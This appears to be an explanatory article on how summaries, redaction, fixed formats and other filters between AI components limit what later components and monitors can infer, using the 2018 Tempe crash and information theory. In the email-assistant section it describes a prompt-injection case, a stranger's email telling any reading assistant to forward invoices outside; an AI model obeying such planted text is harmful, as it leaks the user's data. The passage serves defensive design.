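# How filters between AI components limit what later components can infer

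## What is a filter between AI components?

Many AI systems consist of several parts that pass messages to one another. For example, one model reads documents, another plans, a program calls tools, and another model or a person checks the record. Often, a step between two parts shortens, redacts, rewrites or blocks the message. This step is called a filter, and it limits what the next part can work out about the world. Research on these limits draws on information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much one thing reveals about another, and on experiments with language models, privacy tools and security defences. The problem is older than language models, and the records of a fatal car crash in 2018 show it in unusual detail.

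### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system controlled the car, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

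The driving system's radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected an object. A perception stage then tracked the object and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Path prediction estimated where the object would go from its tracking history (the places where the sensors had already detected it) and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when perception reclassified an object, path prediction stopped using the object's history and used only the new label and the current position. If the new label was "other", path prediction also had no goal for the object and treated it as standing still.

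The perception system changed its classification of the woman repeatedly that night. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. It changed the label to "other" at 5.2 seconds, based on lidar, and back to vehicle at 4.2, each time predicting that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds she had stayed labelled as a vehicle briefly, and the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane, next to the car's own. Over the next second or so, the label alternated between vehicle and "other", and the prediction alternated between travelling along the left lane and standing still. The system then labelled her a bicycle, but it didn't predict a path squarely in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

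A single position cannot show which way an object is moving. The sensors had supplied three seconds of positions, which would have shown an object crossing the lanes from the side.

The discarded history was only part of the reason for the crash. According to the NTSB, path prediction also failed because the system never recognised the woman as a pedestrian and had no goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk that it could assign to anyone. The timeline suggests that the missing goal contributed separately, because at 3.9 seconds before impact the system had about three tenths of a second of history and still predicted travel along the lane. Uber later changed the software to keep all earlier positions when the class changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But that version also allowed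 for jaywalking, among other changes, so the simulation cannot show how much the restored history contributed.

Failed inference was only part of what went wrong in Tempe. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system still classified the woman as a bicycle, but it now predicted a path in the car's lane and recognised that a collision was imminent. It did not brake immediately because Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The operator had an unobstructed view but was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. What a message contains, what its receiver can infer from it and what the receiver then does are separate matters.

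### Components, receivers and the filters in use today

A *component* is a part of an AI system that takes input and produces output, such as a model, a tool, a database or a monitor. A *filter* is any step between two components that changes the message, whether by shortening, redacting, rewriting, encoding, adding noise or blocking. The *receiver* is the component or person that gets the filter's output instead of the original message. Any other information the receiver has is its *side information*, which can come from training, tools, memory or earlier messages.

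In Uber's car, the filter was the rule that dropped old positions, and the receiver was the path prediction component. Its side information included a set of typical goals and a detailed map of the route. When the message contained too little information, the component relied on this side information and predicted movement along the lane, which is usual for objects in lanes but was wrong in this case. Side information often helps a receiver make up for a poor message, but it can also lead the receiver to a confident mistake.

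Summaries are probably the most familiar filter in systems built from language models. In Anthropic's *Multi-agent research system*, a lead agent sends out subagents that "act as intelligent filters". They run searches and return a short result, which in Anthropic's example is a list of firms working on AI agents. The lead agent has to do without anything the list leaves out, or find it again.

A system may also filter what it passes to its own later steps. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context, so the surrounding software, called a harness, cuts or condenses the older part of a long task. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes the harness as what sets a model's tools, its memory between requests and the handling of its context. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's performance. ARC-AGI-3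 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules a model has to discover by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it carried forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning state between requests and compacted long conversations.

That gap shows that the same model can look much weaker when less of its earlier work reaches it. It doesn't measure the effect of any one filter, because the two harnesses differ in more than one respect and compaction is itself a filter. OpenAI had noticed something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes part of that model's trouble in learning over time to a harness that discarded its reasoning and kept trimming the conversation as it grew.

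Other filters are less obvious because engineers think of them as plumbing or as safety features:

- Retrieval picks a few passages from a store of documents, and the model answers from those.
- Redaction strips out names, account numbers or other details.
- A fixed-format output forces a message into set fields, say a date and a yes or no.
- An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers that programs can compare.
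- An output screen inspects a finished answer and lets it through, changes it or blocks it.
- Training-data selection acts much earlier, and its receiver is a model in training, which learns from the documents that remain.
- The record shown to a *monitor* is a filtered version of events. A monitor is a model or person that reads some record of a system's behaviour in order to detect a stated property.

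### An assistant that reads email

The example from here on is a company's assistant made of two models. The reader model opens each incoming email and writes a summary. The planner reads the summary, looks at the calendar, and then moves meetings and sends replies. The system logs the summaries and the planner's actions, and a monitor reads the log for signs that the planner has done something the user would not want.

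A colleague sends an email, X, saying that the hospital has brought her operation forward and asking to move Tuesday's meeting to Friday. M is the summary of that email. The planner needs Y, whether the meeting has to move, but does not need S, the private fact of her operation.

To infer something, in the sense that matters here, is to move from a *prior* probability, held before a message arrives, to a *posterior* probability, held after it. Take 100 emails about meetings, with invented figures for how the reader model handles them:

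| | Summary mentions a change | Summary mentions no change | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meeting has to move | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Meeting stands | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Before reading any summary, the planner should assign a 20% chance that the meeting has to move. If the summary mentions a change, the chance rises to 15 in 20, or 75%. If it mentions none, the chance falls to 5 in 80, or about 6%. These updated probabilities are right only if the planner has accurate information about how the reader model behaves. If the planner treated every mention of a change as correct, one in four of the meetings it moved would not have needed to move.

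Claude Shannon supplied a way to put a single number on the improvement. In Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the *entropy* of an uncertain quantity is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. For two outcomes it reaches its maximum of one bit when they are equally likely. At 20% against 80% it comes to 0.72 bits.

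*Conditional entropy*, H(Y|M), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once the receiver has seen M. After a summary that mentions a change, the entropy is 0.81 bits; after one that mentions none, it is 0.34. The second kind is four times as common, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.34, or about 0.43 bits. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two entropies:

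I(Y;M) = H(Y) − H(Y|M) = 0.72 − 0.43 = 0.29 bits.

Shannon used this difference, and Robert Fano later gave it that name. If the emails always determined Y, they would carry the full 0.72 bits about Y, and the summaries would have lost more than half of that information.

Shannon showed that knowing one quantity never increases the average uncertainty about another, and reduces it unless the two are independent. A particular message can still leave its receiver less certain than before. Here a mention of a change raises the entropy from 0.72 to 0.81 bits, because a 75% chance is closer to even than a 20% chance is. The planner has still learned that it should stop assuming the meeting stands. Mutual information is an average over all the emails and summaries, so it doesn't measure the effect of the colleague's email alone.

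The path from fact to email to summary has a standard description, the *Markov chain* Y → X → M. It means that the summary depends on the fact only by way of the email:

p(m | x, y) = p(m | x).

Once the text of the email (X) is fixed, learning whether the meeting really has to move (Y) would not help predict the wording of the summary (M). The arrows describe this pattern of dependence, which holds even if the reader model adds randomness of its own. Under this condition, M cannot carry more information about Y than X did. Information theorists call this result the data processing inequality.

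Whether the condition holds depends on how the system is built. If the reader model can also open the calendar, or has last week's messages from the same colleague in memory, its summary may reflect facts that were never in the email, and X must include those sources for the chain to be correct. The planner's own calendar is side information that reaches the planner by another route, so it changes what the planner can infer but leaves the chain from Y to M intact. The Tempe crash fits the same scheme if Y is the path the woman was about to take, X is everything the sensors had delivered, and M is the latest label and position.

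All of these quantities also assume that the receiver can draw every conclusion the message supports. Real models often cannot. A measure called usable information counts only what a receiver of limited ability can extract.

### Saving space, withholding facts and keeping out influence

Engineers put filters between components for different reasons, and a filter that does well by one standard can fail badly by another.

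The reader model normally summarizes emails to save space, so the planner does not have to read forty of them to move one meeting. By that standard, a good summary is short and leaves little uncertainty about Y. The summary "She asks to move Tuesday's meeting to Friday because of her operation" meets this standard very well, but it also reveals S completely.

If the aim is to withhold S, the test is *leakage*, the gain in a receiver's ability to infer S. Deleting the last four words removes the explicit mention of the operation but may leave clues. People sometimes move meetings because of an operation, so a planner that can also see a week's sick leave in the calendar may infer one. The summary therefore has to be judged together with what its receiver already knows.

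Blocking influence is a different task from summarising or redacting. Suppose a stranger's email contains a sentence telling any assistant that reads it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The sentence is short, so a summariser may well keep it, and it contains no private fact for a redaction tool to remove. A filter against influence has to limit how the stranger's words change what the planner does. A message with only two fields, one for whether the meeting moves and one for the new day, has no room for the instruction. The sender still affects what goes into those fields, but any assistant that responds to requests must allow some influence of that kind.

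The number of bits that pass through a filter is a poor predictor of this kind of harm. A single wrong "yes" in the first field can move a meeting that should not have been moved, while a long newsletter may pass through in full and change nothing. A filter that drops the stranger's instruction protects the planner, but because the log holds summaries, the monitor also loses the evidence that anyone tried to instruct the planner.

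## What limit does a filter place on everything after it?

In the invented figures for the company's assistant, the emails carried 0.72 bits about whether a meeting had to move, and the summaries carried 0.29. The planner cannot get the other 0.43 bits back by rereading a summary, reasoning about it for longer or passing it to another model. The data processing inequality rules this out for any chain Y → X → M:

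I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;X).

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, which splits the information in a pair of messages into what one gives alone and what the other adds. The split works in either order:

I(Y;X,M) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;M|X) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;X|M).

Here I(Y;M|X) is a *conditional mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y that M brings to someone who already has X. Someone who has the whole email learns nothing more about the meeting from its summary, so this term is zero, and

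I(Y;X) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;X|M).

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so I(Y;M) cannot exceed I(Y;X). The exact loss is I(Y;X|M), the information about Y that someone who had read the summary could still get from the email.

The same argument applies to every later step. If the planner writes a plan from the summary alone and a monitor reads only the plan, the monitor also gets at most 0.29 bits of information about Y. This limit can be desirable, because if a summary carries no information about the colleague's operation, no later component can work it out from that summary alone.

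When I(Y;X|M) = 0, the message M loses no information about Y, and statisticians call it *sufficient* for Y. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare prove that any reversible re-encoding is sufficient, but a message can also be sufficient when it omits almost everything in X. A "yes" or "no" that was always right would keep all 0.72 bits about whether the meeting has to move, but it would not be sufficient for inferring which day the colleague wants instead.

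### Receivers with another route to the facts

The inequality limits only the information the planner can get through M. If the planner has another route to the facts, such as its calendar, it may have information that the summary lacks. Training can also be such a route. For example, a model may identify a famous person in a redacted biography because it learned the facts of her life elsewhere. General expectations, such as that one meeting in five has to move, don't count as another route because they are part of the prior, which the calculation already includes.

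*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) applies this distinction to teams of language-model agents. The agents share some evidence, pass messages forward, and may receive new outside signals, such as a tool's output or a database entry. The paper proves that no such team can do better on average than one ideal decision-maker with all the same evidence. A critic that only rereads the final message therefore cannot improve the best achievable result, but running a test on code can, because it adds new evidence. Real models fall short of the ideal, so a critic may still help them use their evidence better.

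Tran and Kiela (2026) drew the stronger practical conclusion from the inequality that, for a fixed amount of reasoning text, a team that passes its reasoning between agents has no informational advantage over a single agent. According to *PACE* (2026), a paper on multi-agent language models, this holds only if the single agent's reasoning doesn't deteriorate as its context grows. Teams can also gain an advantage when a task needs separate contexts or tools running in parallel. These exceptions don't contradict the theorem, because new tool results change what counts as X, and a model that reasons poorly over a long context has the information but fails to use it.

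When the receiver has side information, K, the inequality takes a conditional form:

I(Y;M|K) ≤ I(Y;X|K),

provided that M depends on Y only by way of X and K. Adding I(Y;K) to both sides gives I(Y;M,K) ≤ I(Y;X,K). The planner may end up knowing more than the email contains, but not more than the email and its side information contain together.

Side information can also make a message more informative than it would be alone. Xie, in lecture notes for a Duke University course on information theory, gives the example of two independent coin tosses. Seeing one coin normally gives no information about the other, but it gives half a bit on average to someone who already knows the total number of heads. Half the time the total is one, and the first coin then determines the second. The rest of the time the total is zero or two, which already determines both coins.

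A filter that judges each message separately can destroy this kind of information completely. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. Each type is equally likely, so each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. Together, the two connector types provide one bit of information, enough to determine whether they match, but the two reports of 50% provide none. Probability reports work when the agents' observations are independent once the outcome and any shared information are known, as with separate noisy sensors on one machine, provided that whoever combines the reports counts the shared information only once.

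### From missing bits to mistakes

The size of a message sets a limit of its own. A message cannot remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, and a message with k possible values has at most log₂ k bits of entropy, so

I(Y;M) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ k.

Engineers may choose the two-field form to keep hostile instructions out. If the form records whether a meeting moves and, if so, to which of five weekdays, it has six possible values and carries at most 2.58 bits about anything. Fifty word-pieces of free text from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 830 bits, so a prose summary that omits Friday probably had room for it. Ao and colleagues use log k as the limit for everything the last agent reads. They proved that when all the agents work from the same evidence, no arrangement of agents can do better than one encoder that writes a single message of that size.

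Fano found a way to turn missing bits into a minimum error rate. Suppose a receiver guesses which of n values Y has and is wrong with probability P. To remove the uncertainty that remains, someone would have to tell it whether the guess was right and, if not, which other value was correct. *Fano's inequality* adds up the most that these two answers can be worth:

H(Y|M) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(n − 1),

where h(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P. In the email example n is 2, so the last term vanishes and h(P) must be at least 0.43. That makes P at least 8.9%. The best rule the planner could follow, moving a meeting exactly when the summary mentions a change, is wrong in 10 emails out of 100, so here the bound is nearly exact.

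It can also be very loose. Suppose the planner has to find the right one of 64 equally likely time slots, which takes 6 bits, from a message with four possible values. At least 4 bits are missing. Since h(P) is never more than 1, Fano's inequality gives

P ≥ (4 − 1) / log₂ 63 ≈ 0.50.

But four messages can lead to at most four different guesses, so the planner must be wrong at least 60 times in 64, or 94% of the time. The bound is weak because it must hold for every situation with 4 missing bits, including those where the receiver can often identify the answer exactly but otherwise has almost no information about it.

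### Noise along a relay

Now let a fair bit pass through a line of components, each of which flips it with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Two flips cancel, so after two steps the bit is wrong with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and after three with probability 0.244. The information left is 1 − h(P):

| Steps | Chance the bit is right | Bits left | Ceiling (0.64 per step) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
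| 1 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The last column comes from a sharper version of the theorem. The ordinary inequality allows a step to lose nothing, while *strong data processing inequalities* give the minimum loss that noise causes. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys and extends these results. The *contraction coefficient* of a step is the largest fraction of information that can survive it, whatever the information is about and however the inputs are distributed. For a bit that flips with probability δ, the coefficient is (1 − 2δ)², which is 0.64 when δ is 0.1. The steps in the relay keep 53%, 60% and 62% of the information that reaches them, and the share approaches 64% as the remaining information approaches zero. After ten steps the ceiling is about 0.01 bits.

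*A Sharp Mutual Information Bound for Binary Pairs* (2026) proves that, among pairs of two-valued variables with the same coefficient, a fair bit with symmetric flips has the most mutual information. The coefficient here is measured for the actual distribution of inputs. When it is 0.64, no such pair can share more than 0.53 bits.

A receiver can get more information when the signal reaches it by more than one route. Polyanskiy and Wu bound the information that passes through a whole network by treating each noisy component as if it worked with a probability equal to its coefficient. The bound is the probability that at least one path of working components connects the source to the receiver. If the fair bit goes to two components separately and the receiver sees both outputs, the bound is 1 − 0.36², or 0.87. The receiver actually gets 0.74 bits, compared with 0.53 from one output.

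This steady decay depends on noise. The coefficient is below 1 if no two inputs can always be told apart by looking at the output, a result that Polyanskiy and Wu credit to Ahlswede and Gács. A redaction tool that always deletes the same words doesn't meet that condition, because emails that differ elsewhere can still be told apart, and running it a second time removes nothing more. A chain of language models could behave either way, depending on whether each step adds new errors or only copies the facts that survived the previous step.

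### Dividing the loss among the stages

When a long chain gives a poor answer, engineers want to know which stage lost the information. *Log-loss* lets them divide the loss exactly among the stages. A forecaster's log-loss is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 75% for the true outcome has a loss of 0.42 bits, and a forecast of 25% has a loss of 2 bits. The lowest possible average loss for a receiver that sees M is the conditional entropy H(Y|M), which it achieves by reporting the correct posterior probabilities.

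Let M₀ be the original evidence and M₁ to M_L the messages after each of L stages. The total extra loss is the sum of the increases at each stage:

H(Y|M_L) − H(Y|M₀) = Σ [H(Y|M_i) − H(Y|M_{i−1})], with i running from 1 to L.

Since M_i comes from M_{i−1} alone, it adds nothing for someone who has M_{i−1}. One can therefore replace H(Y|M_{i−1}) with H(Y|M_{i−1},M_i), and each bracket becomes a conditional mutual information:

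H(Y|M_L) − H(Y|M₀) = Σ I(Y;M_{i−1}|M_i).

No term is negative, so a later stage can never recover information lost at an earlier one. In the relay, the three terms are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.12 bits, for a total of 0.80 bits.

The three components are equally noisy, but the first accounts for more than half of the loss because it receives the most information. A component that scrambled the bit completely would lose one bit at the start of the chain but only 0.20 bits if it came after these three. The terms therefore show where information was lost, but they are a poor guide to which component is worst. Ao and colleagues, who derived the split for language-model agents, also warn against judging a chain by its number of stages or the length of its transcript, since a short chain can lose all the information and a long one loses none if it preserves the correct posterior.

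Real receivers add further loss through their own forecasting errors. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) expresses a receiver's average log-loss as H(Y|M) plus a term for the mismatch between its forecasts and the correct posterior, which is never negative. After a summary that mentions a change, the correct probability that the meeting has to move is 75%. A planner that assumes 90% has an average loss 0.13 bits higher than one that uses 75%, and a planner that assumes 100% has an infinite loss the first time the meeting doesn't have to move.

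Chu and Shen tested whether the theoretical loss predicts the loss measured with actual models. They gave each of two agents a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code that was useful only in combination with the other agent's bit. In one arrangement, the agents reported probabilities, which a formula combined; in the other, a model read all the evidence. With Qwen3.5-27B, the extra loss from reporting probabilities was within 0.020 nats (about 0.03 bits) of the theoretical figure across nine versions of the task. Three of the versions were equally hard for an ideal reader with all the evidence but differed in how much the reports left out, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the match. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B deviated more because it misestimated probabilities and made mistakes reading the full evidence. These were synthetic tasks with known probabilities. In most real pipelines, nobody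 knows the correct posterior, so engineers would have to estimate each term.

### When an average hides a leak

An average such as mutual information can be a badly misleading measure of how much a filter reveals about a secret. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) compares two simple programs, which can be treated here as filters on a random 32-bit access code. The first, an all-or-nothing filter, passes on the entire code if its last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise outputs a fixed placeholder. The second, a tail filter, always passes on only the last five bits.

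Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota (2019) work out this 32-bit case. The all-or-nothing filter leaks about 4.17 bits on average. Four of those come from the one-in-eight chance of revealing all 32, and the rest comes from the placeholder, which rules some codes out. The tail filter leaks 5 bits, so it is worse by mutual information. But an intruder who sees the tail filter's output has one chance in 134 million of guessing the code, compared with at least one in eight for the all-or-nothing filter. A redaction tool that missed one code in eight at random would be about as dangerous as the all-or-nothing filter.

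Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, attributes the problem to what Shannon's measure was designed for. The measure is an average, which suits someone who uses a channel many times, but an intruder may see only one output and need to succeed only once.

Smith's alternative starts from *vulnerability*, the probability that an intruder guesses the secret correctly in one try. Before any message, this is the probability of the likeliest value, max p(s). Afterwards it is the average, over messages, of the highest posterior probability. *Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of the ratio:

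log₂ [ Σ p(m) max p(s|m) / max p(s) ],

where the sum runs over messages m and each maximum over secrets s. The all-or-nothing filter raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 2³² to about 1 in 2³, a leakage of 29 bits. The tail filter's leakage is still 5 bits.

One guess at the whole secret is only one kind of attack. An intruder may want part of the code, have three tries, or set off an alarm by guessing wrong. *g-leakage* covers such cases with a gain function g(w,s), which gives the value to the intruder of taking action w when the secret is s. The intruder's best expected gain before a message is

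V_g = max Σ p(s) g(w,s),

with the maximum over actions w and the sum over secrets s. The gain afterwards is again an average over messages, and g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, give gain functions for partial guesses and for several tries. If g is 1 for the exact secret and 0 for anything else, the result is min-entropy leakage.

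The choice of goal can reverse the ranking of the two filters:

| Intruder's goal | All-or-nothing filter | Tail filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guess the whole code in one try | 12.5% | about 0.0000007% |
| Guess only the last five bits in one try | 16% | 100% |
| Average gain if a right guess earns 1, a wrong guess costs 1 and not guessing costs nothing | 0.125 | 0 |

In the last row, the all-or-nothing filter also helps the intruder because its output shows whether the code has come through, so the intruder can stay silent until it has. With the tail filter, guessing the whole code is never worth the risk.

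In *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) showed that this family includes Shannon entropy if one counts losses instead of gains. They also proved that the data processing inequality holds throughout the family when one averages over messages. An intruder who sees only a processed version of a filter's output therefore does no better on average than one who sees the output itself, whatever the intruder's goal.

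The limit from message size also still applies. For gains between 0 and 1, Mestel cites the "miracle" theorem, which implies that a message with k possible values multiplies an intruder's expected gain by at most k. A yes-or-no field can thus at most double the chance of guessing a four-digit PIN, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. But if the receiver's side information has already narrowed the PIN to two equally likely candidates, the same field can reveal which one is correct. Mestel also extends the bound on correct guesses to secrets that are only related to the filter's input, such as a fact that the email never states but that a reader could infer from its wording.

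## Does passing more bits always allow better decisions?

In Smith's example of two filters on an access code, which filter was more dangerous depended on the intruder's goal. The receiver's goal can matter in a similar way when the receiver is supposed to use the message. Suppose an assistant has to find out whether an invoice is genuine, and both answers are equally likely. An *erasing filter* delivers the right answer 55% of the time and a blank the other 45%. A *flipping filter* always delivers an answer, but 11% of its answers are wrong.

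The erasing filter passes 0.55 bits on average, while the flipping filter passes 1 − h(0.11), or about 0.50. Yet a receiver that has to guess every time does better with the flipping filter. It guesses right 89% of the time with that filter and 77.5% of the time with the erasing filter, where it is right whenever the answer arrives and half the time when it doesn't.

The ranking changes again if mistakes are costly and the receiver can hand a case to a person. Say that a right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and handing the case over earns nothing. The receiver's best average earnings per invoice are then:

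| Cost of a mistake, c | Erasing filter | Flipping filter |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0 |

The erasing filter leads to better decisions once the loss from a mistake exceeds about 3.1. Ao and colleagues prove that the best policy in such cases is to act if the expected loss from acting is no greater than the loss from human review, and otherwise to escalate. When the loss from a mistake is 10, acting is worthwhile only if the receiver is more than 10/11, or 91%, sure. The flipping filter never makes it more than 89% sure, so it escalates every invoice. For 55% of invoices, the erasing filter makes the receiver certain, and the blanks show it which ones to escalate.

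### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one message is better than another for every purpose. A message M′ is a *garbling* of M if someone who had only M could produce M′, using random numbers if need be. In symbols, there must be probabilities K(m′|m), the same for every x, such that

p(m′|x) = Σ K(m′|m) p(m|x),

where the sum runs over the values of M. Blackwell's theorem, which *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates to papers of 1951 and 1953, states that M is at least as good as M′ for every decision, whatever the prior and the payoffs, exactly when M′ is a garbling of M. The theorem assumes that the receiver knows how each filter behaves and makes the best possible use of what it gets.

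*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains the easy half of the theorem. A receiver with M can always generate M′ for itself and then follow whatever rule it would have used with M′, so it never has a reason to prefer M′.

The other half is that if M′ is not a garbling of M, M′ is strictly better for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short geometric proof. The proof uses a decision whose available actions are the possible values of M′. Each rule for using M gives a table of how likely each action is in each state of the world. These tables form a convex set, because a receiver that picks at random between two rules gets a table that lies between theirs. The probabilities of M′ form another such table, which must lie outside the set because otherwise some rule would turn M into M′. A flat surface can separate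 a point from any closed convex set that doesn't contain it, and the coefficients of that surface are payoffs under which M′ does better.

A receiver with the erasing filter can imitate a flipping filter by tossing a coin to fill each blank. If 22% of the answers are blank, this gives exactly 11% errors. With 45% blank, it gives 22.5%, and no other way of using the output gives fewer. A receiver with the flipping filter can't imitate the erasing one, because the flipping filter's output never makes the answer certain. Neither filter is a garbling of the other, so each must be better for some decision, as the table of earnings shows.

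Many pairs of filters are incomparable in this way, so Blackwell's ranking is a partial order. But it does rank some filters that allow the same rate of correct guesses. According to *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (2020), among such filters on a single bit that treat its two values alike, the erasing filter is the best in Blackwell's order and the flipping filter the worst. An erasing filter that blanks the bit 22% of the time also allows 89% correct guesses, and it is at least as good as the flipping filter for every decision.

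The order can help engineers choose what to log. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) points out that engineers can degrade a rich monitoring log into a poorer one, while a poorer log may not support every policy that the rich one did. This is a reason to keep the richer log when nobody knows yet what a monitor will have to detect. Collecting more entries doesn't necessarily make two logs comparable. The paper constructs a case with three states and two signals that meets a full set of known necessary conditions for dominance, but dominance still fails at every sample size.

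### More bits about what?

A garbling can never carry more bits than the message it came from, by the data processing inequality. The reverse doesn't hold, even if one message carries more bits for every possible prior. Information theorists call such a message *more capable*. They call it *less noisy* if it also carries at least as many bits about every other fact to which the original bit is a clue. *Capacity Theorems for Broadcast Channels with Two Channel State Components Known* (2015) gives exact thresholds for erasing and flipping filters. For a filter that flips 11% of its answers, they are:

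| Share of blanks | What the erasing filter guarantees by comparison |
|---:|---|
| up to 22% | At least as good for every decision |
| up to 39% | At least as many bits about any fact the answer is a clue to |
| up to 50% | At least as many bits about the answer itself, for every prior |

At 45% blanks, only the last guarantee holds. Suppose the assistant wants to know whether the supplier is honest, and its clue, whether the invoice is genuine, is right 80% of the time. The erasing filter then passes 0.153 bits about the supplier and the flipping filter passes 0.164, so even the ranking by bits is reversed. *Capacity regions of two new classes of 2-receiver broadcast channels* (Nair, 2009) reports the same reversal with 50% blanks, 11.01% flips and a clue that is right 95% of the time.

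Filters that pass nearly the same number of bits can also allow very different decisions. A filter's capacity is the most bits it can pass under any prior. When the two kinds of filter have the same capacity, the flipping filter passes at most 0.04 bits fewer than the blanking filter, whatever the prior, according to Kougang-Yombi and Hązła (2024), in *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison*. For example, a filter that blanks 50% of bits has almost the same capacity as one that flips 11%, but a later component can guess a fair bit correctly 75% of the time with the first and 89% with the second.

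Some bits are useless because they concern differences that don't affect the decision. An example from Rauh and colleagues can be retold with eight emails that mention a meeting. Three are newsletters, for which it makes no difference what the planner does. In three the meeting stands, and in two it has to move. The planner must choose "keep" or "move" for each, and it scores a point for each right choice about a real meeting. It sees only one of two labels:

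| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 2 newsletters, 2 stand | 1 newsletter, 1 stands, 2 move |
| Filter 2 | 3 newsletters, 1 stands | 2 stand, 2 move |

Filter 2 passes 0.66 bits about the kind of email, and filter 1 passes only 0.31. But with filter 1 the planner can score four points by keeping every email labeled A and moving every email labeled B, while with filter 2 it can score at most three. Filter 2 uses its bits to separate the newsletters, and it gives the same label to four of the five emails on which the planner's choice matters.

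Summaries have the same difficulty. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (Arda and Yener, 2025) calculates how short a summary can be, but the result depends on the measure chosen for how badly the summary departs from the text.

Blackwell's guarantee also depends on the receiver reasoning correctly. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) discusses a broad class of receivers that update their beliefs by some rule other than Bayes's. For each such rule, there is a decision in which a more informative message leads to a worse result. Language models often misjudge probabilities, so experiments are needed to establish whether they can benefit from a more informative message.

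### Sending, choosing and using the facts

Chu and Shen separate three ways a message between agents can fail. The format may lack *sufficiency*, so that even a perfect reader couldn't make the best prediction from it. The sender may fail at *selection* by leaving out a relevant fact that the format had room for. The reader may fail at *utilisation* by misusing facts that did arrive. Chu and Shen tested all three with further synthetic tasks, mainly on the same two Qwen models.

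Probability reports were sufficient in a task about a faulty machine. Three agents each had a private sensor that was right 70% of the time, and all of them also saw a shared inspection. The method for combining their reports was to add their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and subtract the log-odds from the shared evidence twice, since all three reports include it. With both Qwen models, this recovered the correct probability in all 32 possible cases. Without the subtraction, the average loss was 0.560 nats instead of 0.440, which was worse than averaging the three probabilities.

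In the connector example, two honest reports of 50% reveal nothing about whether an order and a delivery match. In a harder version, one agent knew the connector type, capacity and operating temperature that a customer had ordered, and the other knew what the product offered. Pooled probability reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications instead, a model reading them got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the probabilities that their evidence supported, so better calibration would not have recovered the information lost by reporting only probabilities.

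Agents that took turns discussing the order got only 53 of 60 right with the larger Qwen model. In each of the seven errors, a relevant fact never reached the reader, and the same model answered correctly when it had all the facts. The software had advised the first speaker to send at most two facts, although all three relevant ones would have fitted into its share of the 64 tokens (word-pieces) allowed. The facts were therefore left out partly because of the instructions, so the result doesn't show that discussion harms decisions.

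A lookup task tested how a sender selects information without knowing what the receiver needs. One agent had an error code, and another had a manual with a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. When the code was private, the agent with the manual either had to send as many entries as would fit or could wait for the other agent to send the code. In theory, a reliable answer without the code requires a message that grows in proportion to the manual. With 64 entries, sending the code first takes only six bits, and the reply takes one.

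| Within 64 tokens | Send rows at once | Ask first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code private | 74 of 100 right | 100 of 100 |
| Code public | 100 of 100 right | 100 of 100 |

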